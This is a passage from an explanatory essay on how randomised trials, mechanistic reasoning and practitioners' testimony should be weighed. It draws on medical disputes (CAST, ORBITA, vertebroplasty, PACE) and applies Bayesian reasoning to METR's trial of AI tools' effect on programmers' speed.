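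Williamson co-wrote the 2026 paper by Jones and colleagues, which defends a developed form of this view called Evidential Pluralism. Evidential Pluralism also requires that the mechanism be able to account for the *size* of the correlation. If a treatment seems to halve deaths but the only known mechanism could prevent one death in fifty, something else probably explains most of the difference.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer already works roughly this way. When it assesses whether a substance causes cancer, separate groups of experts judge the studies of people, the animal experiments and the evidence on mechanisms, then meet to agree on a classification. Jones and colleagues compare the kinds of study to independent witnesses, because the same bias is unlikely to distort all of them.

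Critics doubt that mechanisms deserve so much weight. In *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011), the philosopher Alex Broadbent calls finding the mechanism "a good goal, but a lousy method" for establishing causes. Others worry that because weighing mechanisms takes more judgement than counting trials, it gives drug companies more room to influence the result. Jones and colleagues reply that reviewers can limit that influence by searching for all the relevant studies, checking each for bias and setting rules for combining them.

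The two views are closer than they seem. Under Evidential Pluralism, a good trial can also be evidence that a mechanism exists, because it makes other explanations of the correlation less likely, so scientists don't always need to know what the mechanism is. The disagreement matters most when trials are small, flawed or contradict each other, or when nobody has run one.

### When a chain of steps counts as evidence

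Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, defends the priority of trials without dismissing mechanisms. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning in Health Care*, argues that high-quality controlled studies can establish a cause without any account of how it works. In *Evidence-based mechanistic reasoning* (2010), Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson set two conditions for using mechanistic reasoning as evidence that a treatment works:

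- The chain of steps from the treatment to the outcome that patients care about must have no important gaps.
- The reasoning must allow for complexity, including other effects of the treatment that could weaken or reverse the expected one.

Clearing a blocked airway would meet both conditions. The causal chain is short, doctors can watch most of it happen, and little else in the body could cancel the benefit.

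Most plausible chains are longer. Someone who is 90% sure of each of six independent steps should be only 0.9^6, or 53%, sure of all six. That calculation leaves out the steps nobody has thought of. As Jones and colleagues report, the philosopher Miriam Solomon warns that accounts of mechanisms often seem complete when they aren't, because an account can be coherent even with parts missing.

A chain can also fail the second condition even when every known step is sound. The paediatrician Benjamin Spock reasoned that babies lying on their backs might inhale vomit and die, so he advised parents to put them to sleep on their fronts. Later studies showed that babies should sleep on their backs. Aronson argues from this case that doctors should not act on a mechanism before showing that the expected outcome occurs. Howick cites drugs for irregular heartbeats as another plausible treatment that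 failed.

The usual argument that AI must save programmers time because it writes code quickly has the same weakness. It leaves out the prompting, waiting and repair work that showed up in METR's screen recordings and in the developers' own process reports.

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013) doubt that mechanisms are even a safe guide to where a trial's result will apply. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* raises four difficulties. Scientists often understand a mechanism only partly, their understanding may not hold outside the laboratory, and mechanisms can behave paradoxically. The fourth is the "extrapolator's circle", which the philosopher Daniel Steel described. Predicting a drug's effect in people from a study of mice requires knowing that the mechanism is similar enough in both, but someone who already knew that much about the mechanism in people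 might not need the mouse study.

These are good reasons for caution, but they don't justify assuming that a result carries over unchanged. That assumption also depends on the mechanism being the same in both places, which people usually haven't checked.

### When a trial is unnecessary

Gordon Smith and Jill Pell searched for randomised trials of parachutes, found none, and reported this in a satirical 2003 review. According to Scientific American, they suggested that the most radical supporters of evidence-based medicine take part in such a trial, with a placebo for some of the jumps. Their serious point was that some treatments work so obviously that they don't need a trial.

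Fifteen years later, Yeh, Valsdottir and colleagues (2018) ran the trial, reported in *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft*. They asked 92 people on aircraft whether they would jump with either a parachute or an empty backpack, assigned at random. Sixty-four refused, and the researchers judged five others unsuitable. These 69 people had been flying at an average of 9,146 metres. The remaining 23, most of whom were the researchers themselves, jumped from parked aircraft, from an average height of 0.6 metres. Nobody in either group died or suffered a major injury, so parachutes made no difference in this trial.

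The joke illustrates a real problem with trials of treatments that people already believe in. Those who expect to benefit most may refuse to risk going without, leaving the trial with people for whom the treatment matters little. The developers who held back tasks from METR's second experiment may have affected its results in a similar way.

Readers can see that the aircraft's height is the problem with the parachute trial because they know how parachutes work. Such a detail is harder to spot in an ordinary trial, and someone with experience of the treatment may be the first to notice it.

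The parachute comparison can also mislead, since few treatments have such large effects. In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (2007), Glasziou and colleagues proposed a way to tell which ones do. They argue that if patients improve at least ten times as fast with a treatment as without it, other differences between the patients are very unlikely to explain the result. In one of their examples, a parent removes an object from a child's nose by blowing into the child's mouth while blocking the clear nostril. If a bead that has been stuck for three hours comes out within seconds, a control group isn't needed to show that the technique worked.

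The reason for such a high threshold is that a hidden factor has to be very powerful to create so large a ratio. Suppose one factor triples the chance of recovery and is three times as common among treated patients. By a standard bound in epidemiology, the largest ratio it could create on its own is

*(3 × 3) / (3 + 3 − 1) = 1.8*

It would take about four independent factors of that strength, all favouring the treatment, to produce a ratio of ten. Parachutes easily exceed that ratio. When Yeh and colleagues planned their trial, they assumed that people would jump from 4,000 metres, and that 99% of those without a parachute would die or suffer major injury, compared with about 5% of those with one. That is a ratio of about 20, and they calculated that 14 people would be enough to detect it.

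GRADE, which many panels use to write medical guidelines, applies a less strict version of the same idea. It rates the certainty of the evidence about each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and observational evidence usually starts at low. Panels can then lower the rating for bias, inconsistent results, imprecision, signs that unfavourable studies are missing, or indirectness. Indirectness means that the people, treatments or outcomes studied differ from the ones in question.

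Panels can also raise the rating of observational evidence, by one level if a treatment more than doubles a risk or cuts it by more than half, and by two if it changes the risk more than fivefold. They can also raise it if larger doses have larger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it. They are generally reluctant to raise it when the studies have other serious flaws.

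Under these rules, METR's first trial would start with a high rating. A panel might lower it for imprecision, because the slowdown could have been as small as 2%. If the question were about today's coding agents, the panel would have a strong case for lowering it again for indirectness.

The rules for large effects lend little support to most programmers' accounts. Someone who saves 20% of the time on a task works 1.25 times as fast, a difference that slightly easier tasks could explain. Many people in METR's survey of technical workers reported much larger gains, but they had only imagined how the work would have gone without AI. Their ratios are therefore much less convincing than those Glasziou's rule covers, which compare two observed rates.

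### What the two sides agree on

Neither side believes that a trial is reliable just because it is randomised, or that expertise alone is enough. In *Evidence based medicine* (1996), an early defence of the movement, Sackett and colleagues reject "cookbook" medicine and want doctors to combine research with their own expertise and their patients' choices. Deaton and Cartwright say they oppose only "magical thinking" about trials. They accept that a trial alone can show that a treatment works somewhere, or refute a claim that it never does.

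They also largely agree that understanding a mechanism helps in judging where a result applies. *Mechanisms Matter* (2026), a paper on how to combine evidence, notes that even the firmest supporters of evidence-based medicine accept this, though Howick and colleagues show how easily such judgments can go wrong. Aronson, who used Spock's advice as a warning, also worked with Williamson and others on *The use of mechanistic reasoning in assessing coronavirus interventions* (2020), which examined how evidence about mechanisms could help in managing COVID-19 when doctors considered it systematically alongside other studies.

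Both sides distinguish evidence of a mechanism from a convincing story about one. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* defines mechanistic reasoning as reasoning that must start from evidence that the mechanism exists. A programmer who says AI must save time because it types faster than people has told a story. If the programmer also has recordings that show where the time went, others can check each step.

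## How have such disputes ended in medicine?

Howick's example of drugs for irregular heartbeats comes from a trial whose results doctors did not want to believe. Hundreds of thousands of people were taking the drugs when researchers found that they more than doubled the death rate in heart attack survivors. Doctors or patients also rejected trial results in three later disputes, over stents, bone cement and exercise therapy, and had stronger grounds for doing so.

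### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat

After a heart attack, many people have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that these beats are a risk factor for death and that doctors often treated them with drugs. Because the beats can set off a fatal rhythm, doctors expected that suppressing them would prevent deaths. They could see the first part of this happen, as the extra beats disappeared from patients' heart recordings.

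The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the deaths fell too. It randomly assigned only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, giving them either a drug or a placebo. In April 1989, the trial's safety board found that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo, and the organisers stopped both drugs. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%). The researchers could not explain the extra deaths.

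A single doctor could hardly have noticed this. Among 20 such patients, the drugs would have raised the expected number of deaths over ten months from 0.7 to 1.7, while the recordings continued to make the treatment look effective.

Many doctors were angry. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989), an editorial by a Cleveland Clinic cardiologist, describes how they learned of the result from newspapers and television, at the same time as their patients. Manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking the two drugs. The editorial lists questions doctors were asking, including whether the trial's design was adequate and how well the drugs worked from a clinician's point of view. The complaint about publicity had no bearing on whether the drugs were killing people. The doubts about the design might have, but the editorial names no flaw that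 could have made beneficial drugs appear to more than double the number of deaths.

A third drug, moricizine, had shown no clear excess of deaths in 1989, so the researchers kept testing it. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients who took it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it. The researchers stopped that trial early too.

One narrower objection has lasted. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, accepts the warning against flecainide for heart attack survivors but argues that doctors wrongly extended it to people with other heart conditions, whom CAST had not studied. Maloney had also pointed out that the data covered only people with a previous heart attack. The objection concerns external validity. It doesn't undermine the trial's own result or show that flecainide is safe for people with other heart conditions.

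### Stents for chest pain

Angina is chest pain that occurs when the heart muscle gets too little blood, usually during exertion. In percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), a doctor widens a narrowed artery with a balloon and usually leaves a small tube called a stent to hold it open. For people with stable angina, PCI is mainly meant to relieve symptoms. The COURAGE trial found that PCI did not reduce deaths or heart attacks in these patients, even after up to 25 years (Swain, 2026, *No clinical benefit for PCI in stable coronary artery disease*).

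Cardiologists had good reason to think the procedure relieved pain. Their patients felt better afterwards, and unblinded trials also showed improvement. In one from the early 1990s, balloon treatment added 96 seconds to the time patients could exercise on a treadmill.

Rasha Al-Lamee of Imperial College London and her colleagues ran the first trial with a placebo procedure, reported in *Percutaneous coronary intervention in stable angina (ORBITA)* in 2017. They spent six weeks adjusting the medication of patients with one severely narrowed artery, then randomly assigned 105 patients to PCI and 95 to the placebo. The patients were heavily sedated and wore headphones playing music, so they could not tell which they were getting.

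Six weeks later, exercise time had risen by 28.4 seconds with PCI and 11.8 seconds with the placebo. The difference of 16.6 seconds had a 95% confidence interval from −8.9 to 42.0. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a gain of 30 seconds, and the interval includes both 30 and zero, so the result was disappointing but did not show that stents were useless. MDedge's *ORBITA* (2017) reports that the New York Times nevertheless ran a front-page headline that stents "Fail to Ease Chest Pain".

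The Society for Cardiovascular Angiography and Interventions, whose members perform PCI, disputed the result in a statement that Medical Xpress published as *SCAI examines strengths and weaknesses of sham PCI trial* (2017). It called the trial too small and too short, and exercise time too subjective a measure. It also objected that patients were taking three times as many heart pills as usual, and that one in six had no symptoms left before the procedure. Doctors would not normally put a stent in someone without symptoms. The cardiologist Martin Leon added that few patients in ordinary practice could get such intensive drug treatment.

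*Achieving Optimal Medical Therapy*, a later paper on the same patients, confirms that they were taking a median of three drugs for angina. The drugs could plausibly have left little pain for a stent to relieve.

Al-Lamee and her colleague Darrel Francis answered several of the other complaints, as the Lown Institute's *The ORBITA debate continues* recounts. An earlier trial that favoured PCI had been about the same size, with 212 patients. A longer trial was unlikely to help, because PCI restores blood flow immediately. And the patients' own doctors had already decided that they needed a stent. These are good answers, but only another trial could determine the effect of the medication.

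The same group ran such a trial, ORBITA-2, which Rajkumar, Foley and colleagues (2023) report in *A Placebo-controlled Trial of Percutaneous Coronary Intervention for Stable Angina*. Before the procedure (PCI), 301 patients stopped their angina drugs and recorded their pain on a phone every day for two weeks. Only those who had at least one episode could continue. Twelve weeks after the procedure, about 40% of the PCI group were free of angina, compared with 15% of the placebo group. PCI patients could also exercise for 59.5 seconds longer than placebo patients (interval 16 to 103).

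The cardiologists were therefore right that stents can relieve angina, but they had overestimated the effect. The gain of 59.5 seconds is well below the 96 seconds in the unblinded trial, and about 59% of PCI patients still had symptoms. Rajkumar and colleagues note that a full dose of a single angina drug adds a similar 48 to 55 seconds.

Whether medication explains the difference between the two trials is less certain. The gap in exercise time is about 43 seconds. The two intervals imply standard errors of about 13 and 22 seconds, which gives the gap a standard error of

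*√(13² + 22²) ≈ 26 seconds*

Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. ORBITA-2 also required recent symptoms, included people with more than one narrowed artery and used a more sensitive main outcome, the daily symptom record. The medication objection fits the evidence well, but nobody has randomly assigned patients to have PCI with or without heavy medication.

The daily record was more subjective than a treadmill test, which the cardiologists' society had already called too subjective, but it worked because the patients didn't know which procedure they had had. Patients' descriptions of their pain also helped predict whether they would be free of symptoms after PCI. In *Symptoms, coronary artery disease and percutaneous coronary intervention*, Chotai, Chiew and Al-Lamee (2025) report that patients with typical angina, which comes on with exertion and eases with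 rest, had almost twice the odds of this outcome as those with atypical pain. Measurements of how badly the artery had narrowed were a poor guide to how severe the symptoms were.

More recently, *Randomized, Placebo-Controlled Trial of Chronic Total Occlusion Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* (2026) found a benefit in people with one completely blocked artery. Treated patients had about 31 more days without angina over six months than the placebo group, though the trial had only 50 patients and the interval around that estimate runs from 11 to 51 days.

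### Cement for broken vertebrae

People with osteoporosis can break a vertebra with little or no force, and some are left in severe pain. In vertebroplasty, a doctor injects bone cement into the broken vertebra to stiffen it. *Efficacy and safety of vertebroplasty for treatment of painful osteoporotic vertebral fractures*, the published plan for one of the first trials, describes earlier studies that reported rapid pain relief. Some had no control group, and others compared people who accepted the treatment with people who refused it. Doctors in the United States had performed the procedure tens of thousands of times before anyone tested it in a blinded trial, according to the Johns Hopkins Arthritis Center.

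Two blinded trials of vertebroplasty appeared together in 2009. *A Randomized Trial of Vertebroplasty for Osteoporotic Spinal Fractures* (Kallmes, Comstock and colleagues, 2009) compared the treatment with a simulated procedure in 131 patients and found similar improvements in pain and disability. In the other trial, pain had fallen after three months by 2.6 points out of 10 with vertebroplasty and by 1.9 points with a simulated procedure. The adjusted difference was 0.6 points, with a confidence interval from −0.7 to 1.8. The researchers had planned for 200 patients but enrolled only 78, which widened the interval.

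Patients in both groups of both trials got better, so much of the improvement that doctors had seen would probably have happened without the cement.

Practitioners objected that the fractures in the 2009 trials were too old. Clark, Bird and colleagues (2015), in *Vertebroplasty for acute painful osteoporotic fractures (VAPOUR)*, pointed out that most were well past six weeks. In *Early Vertebroplasty for Severely Painful Acute Osteoporotic Compression Fractures*, Clark and Diamond (2023) explain why this might matter. A fresh fracture is soft and contains pockets of fluid, and it hurts when the patient's weight compresses it. Cement can spread through the soft bone and brace it, but after about four weeks new bone starts to get in the way. The average fracture in the 2009 trials was 12 or 18 weeks old, depending on the trial, and doctors injected less than 3 ml of cement.

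Kallmes and colleagues studied older fractures because guidelines recommended vertebroplasty for fractures that had not responded to other treatment. They therefore required at least three weeks of that treatment first. Their result applied to much of what doctors were then doing, even if it provided little evidence about fresh fractures. But in 2003, six years before the trials, Clark and Diamond had already described treating patients one to two weeks after a fracture, so they had not invented the objection to rescue the procedure.

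VAPOUR tested the idea in 120 patients with severe pain, 79% of whom had the procedure within three weeks of the fracture. At every check from three days to six months, those who received cement were more likely to have only mild pain. The benefit was concentrated in patients treated within three weeks of the fracture, and those treated between four and six weeks after it had no net benefit.

A larger Dutch-led trial, VERTOS IV, found no difference between cement and the sham procedure in 180 patients. Firanescu, Lohle and colleagues (2011), in *A randomised sham controlled trial of vertebroplasty*, planned it to resolve the conflict between the 2009 trials and an unblinded trial in which vertebroplasty relieved pain. They called the fractures acute, but patients could enrol provisionally with up to nine weeks of pain, and *Predictive Factors for Sustained Pain after (sub)acute Osteoporotic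 Vertebral Fractures* reports delays of up to 12 weeks or more before the procedure. Only 17 of the 90 patients who received cement had it within three and a half weeks.

Clark and Diamond conclude that the trials agree once they are sorted by the age of the fracture. That may be right, but VAPOUR also used more cement than the other trials, and its patients were older, in more pain and more often in hospital. For the placebo, doctors in VAPOUR numbed only the skin, while those in other trials also injected anaesthetic close to the bone, which might have relieved some pain in the placebo groups. Clark and Diamond reply that the anaesthetic wears off within two hours and so could hardly relieve pain for months.

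The blinded evidence for vertebroplasty within three weeks of a fracture comes from 93 patients in VAPOUR, a trial run by Clark and Diamond. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, combined VAPOUR with the other trials and found no support for the procedure at any fracture age. Clark and Diamond argue that this broke the review's own rule against combining trials of very different patients, and they point out that its authors had run the 2009 trials. On both sides, then, people with a stake in the answer have judged the evidence. Another blinded trial, limited to fractures less than three weeks old, would be more informative than another review of the existing trials.

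### Exercise and talking therapy for ME/CFS

In the fourth dispute, most of the objectors were patients. Myalgic encephalomyelitis, or chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), causes disabling fatigue that typically gets worse after exertion. Many patients tried to stay within their limits, an approach called pacing. In surveys by patients' organisations, many said exercise programmes had harmed them. The researchers who ran the British PACE trial thought fear of activity and loss of fitness helped keep people ill. If so, patients might improve by gradually doing more, or by changing how they thought about their symptoms.

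The PACE trial randomly assigned 641 patients to specialist medical care alone or with one of three additions: pacing therapy, graded exercise therapy or cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). The main outcomes were patients' answers to questionnaires on fatigue and physical function. After a year, the exercise and CBT groups had improved more on both measures than the other two groups.

*Specialist treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome/ME* compares patients in ordinary English clinics with those in the trial. In the trial's exercise and CBT groups, average fatigue fell from 28 to 20 out of 33, and physical function rose from just under 40 to 58 out of 100. About 41% of these patients rated their health as much or very much better, compared with 28% in the ordinary clinics. *Recovery from chronic fatigue syndrome after treatments given in the PACE trial* (White, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2013),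 the trial researchers' analysis of recovery, put the recovery rate at over a fifth for each treatment.

Critics noticed that this analysis did not follow the plan White, Sharpe and colleagues (2007) had published in *Protocol for the PACE trial*. To count as recovered under the plan, a patient needed a physical function score of at least 85, among other requirements. The researchers later lowered this threshold to 60. But patients could enter the trial with a score of 65, so someone could get slightly worse and still meet it.

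A patient, Alem Matthees, won access to the trial's data in a freedom of information case in 2016. He and others then reanalysed it for *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome* (Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues, 2018). They used the outcomes and analyses in the trial's original plan and found only weak evidence that either treatment worked.

Three of the trial's researchers defended their conclusions in *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome* (Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder, 2019). The PACE team has said it changed the main outcome measures before examining the results, with the approval of the trial's oversight committee. In *Response* (2019), Wilshire and Kindlon argue that the researchers treated the protocol as a preliminary plan they could improve, when they should have treated it as a contract.

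If the researchers had not seen the results, they could not have chosen measures to suit them. But patients and therapists in PACE knew which treatment each patient was getting, so the staff might have had some idea of how well the treatments were working. The new thresholds can inflate the number of people who count as recovered, but they do not change the average scores.

The average scores are open to a different objection, because the patients judged their own health and knew which treatment they had received. *Myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome*, an overview of the evidence in German, lists this among the main criticisms, together with suggestive passages in the treatment manuals. It also describes an analysis in which patients benefited, especially from exercise, if they became less fearful of activity. This result fits the researchers' theory, but one would also expect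 it if treatment changed how patients described their symptoms without changing the illness much, and we cannot tell which explanation is right from questionnaires alone.

The trial offers less support for the patients' reports of harm. *A scoping review of 'Pacing' for management of Myalgic Encephalomyelitis/Chronic Fatigue Syndrome* reports that physical function got worse in 25% of participants with pacing, 18% with medical care alone, 11% with exercise and 9% with CBT. These figures are also self-reported, so they have the same weakness as the main results. Therapists in the trial may have been more careful than those elsewhere, and people too ill to attend a clinic could not take part. But people who had been harmed were probably more likely to answer a survey, so the surveys cannot show how common harm was.

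In October 2021, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes treatment guidelines for England, changed its advice on ME/CFS. It told clinicians not to offer patients exercise programmes with fixed increases in activity, and to offer CBT only to help people manage symptoms, not as a cure. Its committee considered patients' accounts as well as trials, and rated the trial evidence as low or very low quality.

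The patients had persuaded NICE, but no new trial had proved them right in the way that ORBITA-2 proved the cardiologists right. The reanalysis weakened the claim that the treatments led to recovery, but it did not show that exercise usually does harm.

### How often do accepted treatments fail?

These disputes began with treatments already in use, and researchers have tried to count how often such treatments fail when tested. Vinay Prasad and colleagues (2013) reviewed ten years of articles in a leading medical journal. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* reports that 27% of the original articles in their review re-examined an established practice, and 40% of those found it ineffective or harmful. Prasad calls such a finding a medical reversal.

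The 40% reversal rate doesn't show that 40% of what doctors do is useless, because researchers are more likely to test a practice they already doubt, and a leading journal may prefer surprising results. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 common practices don't work. If researchers test 60 of those 100 but only 90 of the 900 that do work, 60 of their 150 tests will find failures. The reversal rate will be 40%, although only 10% of all the practices fail. The reversal rate could also be too low, if doctors refuse to test treatments they are sure of.

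The rate also depends on where researchers look and what they count. *The frequency of medical reversals* covers 1,542 trials in leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018. It found 64 reversals, which is 13% of the 495 trials that tested established practices and 4% of all the trials. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, found 396 reversals. That count shows that reversals are not rare, but it is not a rate.

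These figures are a reason not to treat wide use and professional confidence as proof that something works. They don't measure how often practitioners' objections to a trial are right, because nobody counted the objections.

### Which objections held?

| Dispute | Main objection | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| CAST | The design may have been inadequate | Failed; another drug of the same kind also did harm |
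| ORBITA | Heavy medication hid the benefit | Largely held in a new blinded trial |
| Vertebroplasty | The fractures were too old | Unresolved; one blinded trial supports it |
| PACE | The researchers changed how they measured success | Held for the recovery claims; harm remains unproven |

The most successful objections were specific enough to check. The cardiologists named a feature of ORBITA that could have hidden a benefit, and researchers could remove it. The PACE critics could compare the analysis with a published plan and rerun the numbers. People who doubted CAST's design offered nothing comparable to test.

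The kind of result also mattered. Factors such as heavy medication, old fractures and too few patients can hide a real benefit, so critics can reasonably object to a trial that finds no clear effect. It is much harder to explain how a helpful drug could appear to more than double the number of deaths. METR's 2025 trial falls somewhere between these cases because it measured a slowdown, but the interval around that estimate nearly reached zero.

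Neither a stake in the result nor expertise distinguished good objections from bad ones. The cardiologists earned their living from stents but were largely right about the medication, and the doctors who trusted the heart drugs were also experts.

Four cases are too few to support a general rule, and they are well known partly because people fought over them. Most objections to trials probably fade without anyone testing them. Even if these four were a random sample and two of the objections had clearly proved correct, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such objections that are correct would run from about 7% to 93%.

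## How can a trial and an account be combined?

The cardiologists who objected to ORBITA were probably right that heavy medication had hidden some of the benefit of stents, but their objection didn't establish how large the benefit was. Bayesian statistics can quantify such an objection by starting from what someone believed beforehand and adjusting that belief according to how precise the new evidence is.

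Suppose a programmer at a small company wants to know how AI affects the time her own tasks take. She has the result of METR's 2025 trial, and she has what she and her colleagues have noticed at work. She can write the effect she cares about as

*h = t + d*

Here *t* is the true average effect for the developers and tasks in the trial, *d* is the difference between their setting and hers, and *h* is the effect on her own work. All three are in log time, so adding them means multiplying task times. For example, if *t* is 0.174 (19% more time) and *d* is −0.3, then *h* is −0.126, or 12% less time.

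Process reports and knowledge of the setting usually bear on *d*. The programmer may know that her project is small and new, or that she runs several agents at once. Neither fact suggests METR measured *t* wrongly. An account bears on *t* only if it reveals an error in how the researchers measured times or in which tasks they ended up comparing. For example, some developers in METR's second experiment said they had abandoned tasks after learning they could not use AI.

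### From the trial to her own work

METR's estimate of *t* is 0.174, with a standard error *s* of 0.079. The programmer may also have had an expectation before she read about the trial. Statisticians call this a prior and describe it by its centre *m* and its standard deviation *p*. She could borrow the developers' own forecast of 24% less time, which makes *m* −0.274, and set *p* to 0.3. Someone with this prior is 95% sure that the effect lies between 58% less time and 37% more. The combined estimate is a weighted average:

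*w = (1/s²) / (1/s² + 1/p²) = 160 / (160 + 11) ≈ 0.935*

*estimate of t = 0.935 × 0.174 + 0.065 × (−0.274) ≈ 0.145*

That is about 16% more time, so a fairly optimistic prior moves the estimate by only three percentage points. *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, a statistics exercise based on the trial, suggests trying a model that allows for differences between developers. The standard error might be somewhat larger in that model. If it were 0.1, the combined estimate would be 14% more time.

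The programmer still has to allow for *d*. If she has no idea whether AI works better or worse in her setting than in the trial, she can centre *d* on zero, but she can't assume that it is exactly zero. Suppose she gives it a standard deviation of 0.3. The uncertainty about *t* is now 0.076, and the two combine to give *h* a standard deviation of

*√(0.076² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.31*

Her 95% range for *h* is 0.145 ± 0.607, or from 37% less time to 112% more. The table shows how this range depends on her prior and on the standard deviation she allows for *d*.

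| Prior for the trial's effect | No allowance | Allowance of 0.1 | Allowance of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% more to 39% more | 7% less to 53% more | 35% less to 119% more |
| Developers' forecast (24% less) | 0.5% less to 34% more | 10% less to 48% more | 37% less to 112% more |
| Economists' forecast (39% less) | 2% less to 32% more | 11% less to 46% more | 38% less to 109% more |

Changing the prior moves either end of the range by at most ten percentage points, while raising the allowance from zero to 0.3 makes the range about four times as wide. So people who argue about the trial mostly disagree about how far its result applies elsewhere, even when they seem to be arguing about whether METR got it right.

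A much narrower prior would matter more. With a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the developers' forecast would pull the estimate of *t* almost to zero. But the programmer would need to have been 95% sure beforehand that AI saved between 8% and 38%.

### How large should the allowance be?

Someone who says that the trial doesn't apply to her has given a reason for a large allowance, which widens the range in both directions. The wider range includes AI cutting her time by a third, but also AI doubling it. To move the estimate towards a saving, she needs a reason to think that AI works better in her setting than in the trial. If her knowledge of her project persuades her to centre *d* on −0.2 instead of zero, the estimate for her own work becomes 5% less time, with a range from 48% less to 74% more. The probability that AI saves her time rises from 32% to 57%.

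*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* provides some evidence about the size of the allowance. It estimates how much true effects usually vary between randomised trials of similar treatments. The typical standard deviation was 0.22 in a collection of medical trials and 0.31 in a much smaller collection from economics. These figures describe how far one study's true effect lies from the average of its group. For the difference between two studies, the standard deviation is √2 times as large, or 0.31 and 0.44. An allowance of 0.3 is therefore modest, especially since one programmer can differ from the average of her own workplace.

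Research on coding assistants also suggests that the setting matters a great deal. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of productivity, measuring effects in standard deviations to compare studies with different outcomes. The average gain was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the type of setting accounted for about 36% of the variation between studies. A programmer at a company might centre *d* slightly below zero because of this, but the difference between companies and open-source projects could easily be chance. The studies also date from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how much newer agents have changed the effect.

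### What testimony is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a report supports one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of hearing the report if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of hearing it if the rival is true:

*odds after the report = odds before × likelihood ratio*

The programmer starts with a 32% chance that AI saves time on work like hers, or odds of 0.47 to 1. Then a colleague who does similar work says AI makes him feel faster. Perhaps 90% of people would say this if AI saved them time, and 75% would say it if AI didn't. The likelihood ratio is 90/75, or 1.2, so her probability rises only to 36%. The 90% and 75% are invented, but they should be close to each other, because in METR's trial most developers believed AI had sped them up and most were slower with it.

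Suppose the colleague instead says that he gave an agent 40 routine upgrades last month, that reviewers accepted 36 unchanged, and that writing the instructions and checking the results took him six hours. This would be surprising if AI worked in their office as it did in the trial. According to *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, most of the developers said they had made major changes to clean up AI code. If the programmer would hear such a report 30% of the time when AI helps and 5% of the time when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 6 and her probability that AI helps rises to 74%. Because she can look up the reviews, he is also less likely to have invented or misremembered them.

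A detailed report can still have a likelihood ratio near 1. The complaint "It keeps ignoring our conventions" may be accurate and useful, but she would expect to hear it whether or not AI saves time overall.

More reports help only if they are independent. If ten colleagues each said they felt faster and their errors were unrelated, their reports would have a combined likelihood ratio of 1.2^10, or about 6. But if AI makes work feel quicker to nearly everyone, the ten reports share the same error and provide little more evidence than one report.

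How she found these people also matters. Suppose AI saves time for either 60% or 20% of the staff at a large company. If she picks three people at random and all three show her convincing evidence of a saving, the likelihood ratio is 0.6³/0.2³, or 27, in favour of the higher figure. If she instead reads the same three accounts on a company forum where only pleased users post, she would almost certainly have found three success stories whichever figure is right, so the ratio is close to 1, even if all three accounts are true.

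Surveys have the same problem when few people answer. Suppose that 10% of people have very large gains. If 6.5% of them reply to an emailed survey and only 1.5% of everyone else does, the overall response rate would be 2%, about the same as in METR's survey of technical workers. People with very large gains would make up about a third of the respondents.

Trials can also lose AI enthusiasts, as METR's second experiment did. TFD roughly estimated what the result would have been with them included. The data showed a 6% speedup overall. Assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that AI helped them about as much as it helped the most favourable cases in the data, or more, raised the estimate to 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured AI and does not offer 20% as a best guess, since nobody has data on the missing work.

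### Correcting a self-report

METR's trial provides a way to correct people's outcome estimates. The developers believed that they had taken 20% less time with AI, which is −0.223 in log time, and the measured effect was 0.174. Their average error was

*−0.223 − 0.174 ≈ −0.40*

Suppose someone says that AI lets her finish in half the time. The natural logarithm of one half is −0.693, and subtracting the error gives −0.296, or about 26% less time. Multiplying the reported time by 1.19/0.80, or about 1.49, makes the same correction without logarithms. This correction would reduce the threefold speed gain that the median respondent reported in METR's survey to a twofold one.

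This assumes that differences between people's reports fully reflect real differences in how much AI helps them. If only half of each difference is real, the person who says "half the time" is saving about 6%. If the reports contain no information about who benefits more, the best estimate for her is the trial's average, which is 19% more time. METR's trial was too small to show which assumption is most accurate.

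The size of the error is uncertain too. METR (2026) knows of only one study that compared a survey with an experiment on the same people and the same measure, and that is its own trial of 16 developers. The error may also have changed with newer tools, for several reasons:

- When an agent finishes in two hours what would take 20 by hand, a person can hardly be mistaken about whether it saved time, though she may still misjudge how much.
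- People who work on something else while an agent runs may lose track of their time, as some told METR, and could err in either direction.
- People who now do almost everything with AI have to compare it with an increasingly distant memory of working without it.
- Some people have heard about METR's result and already lower their estimates because of it.

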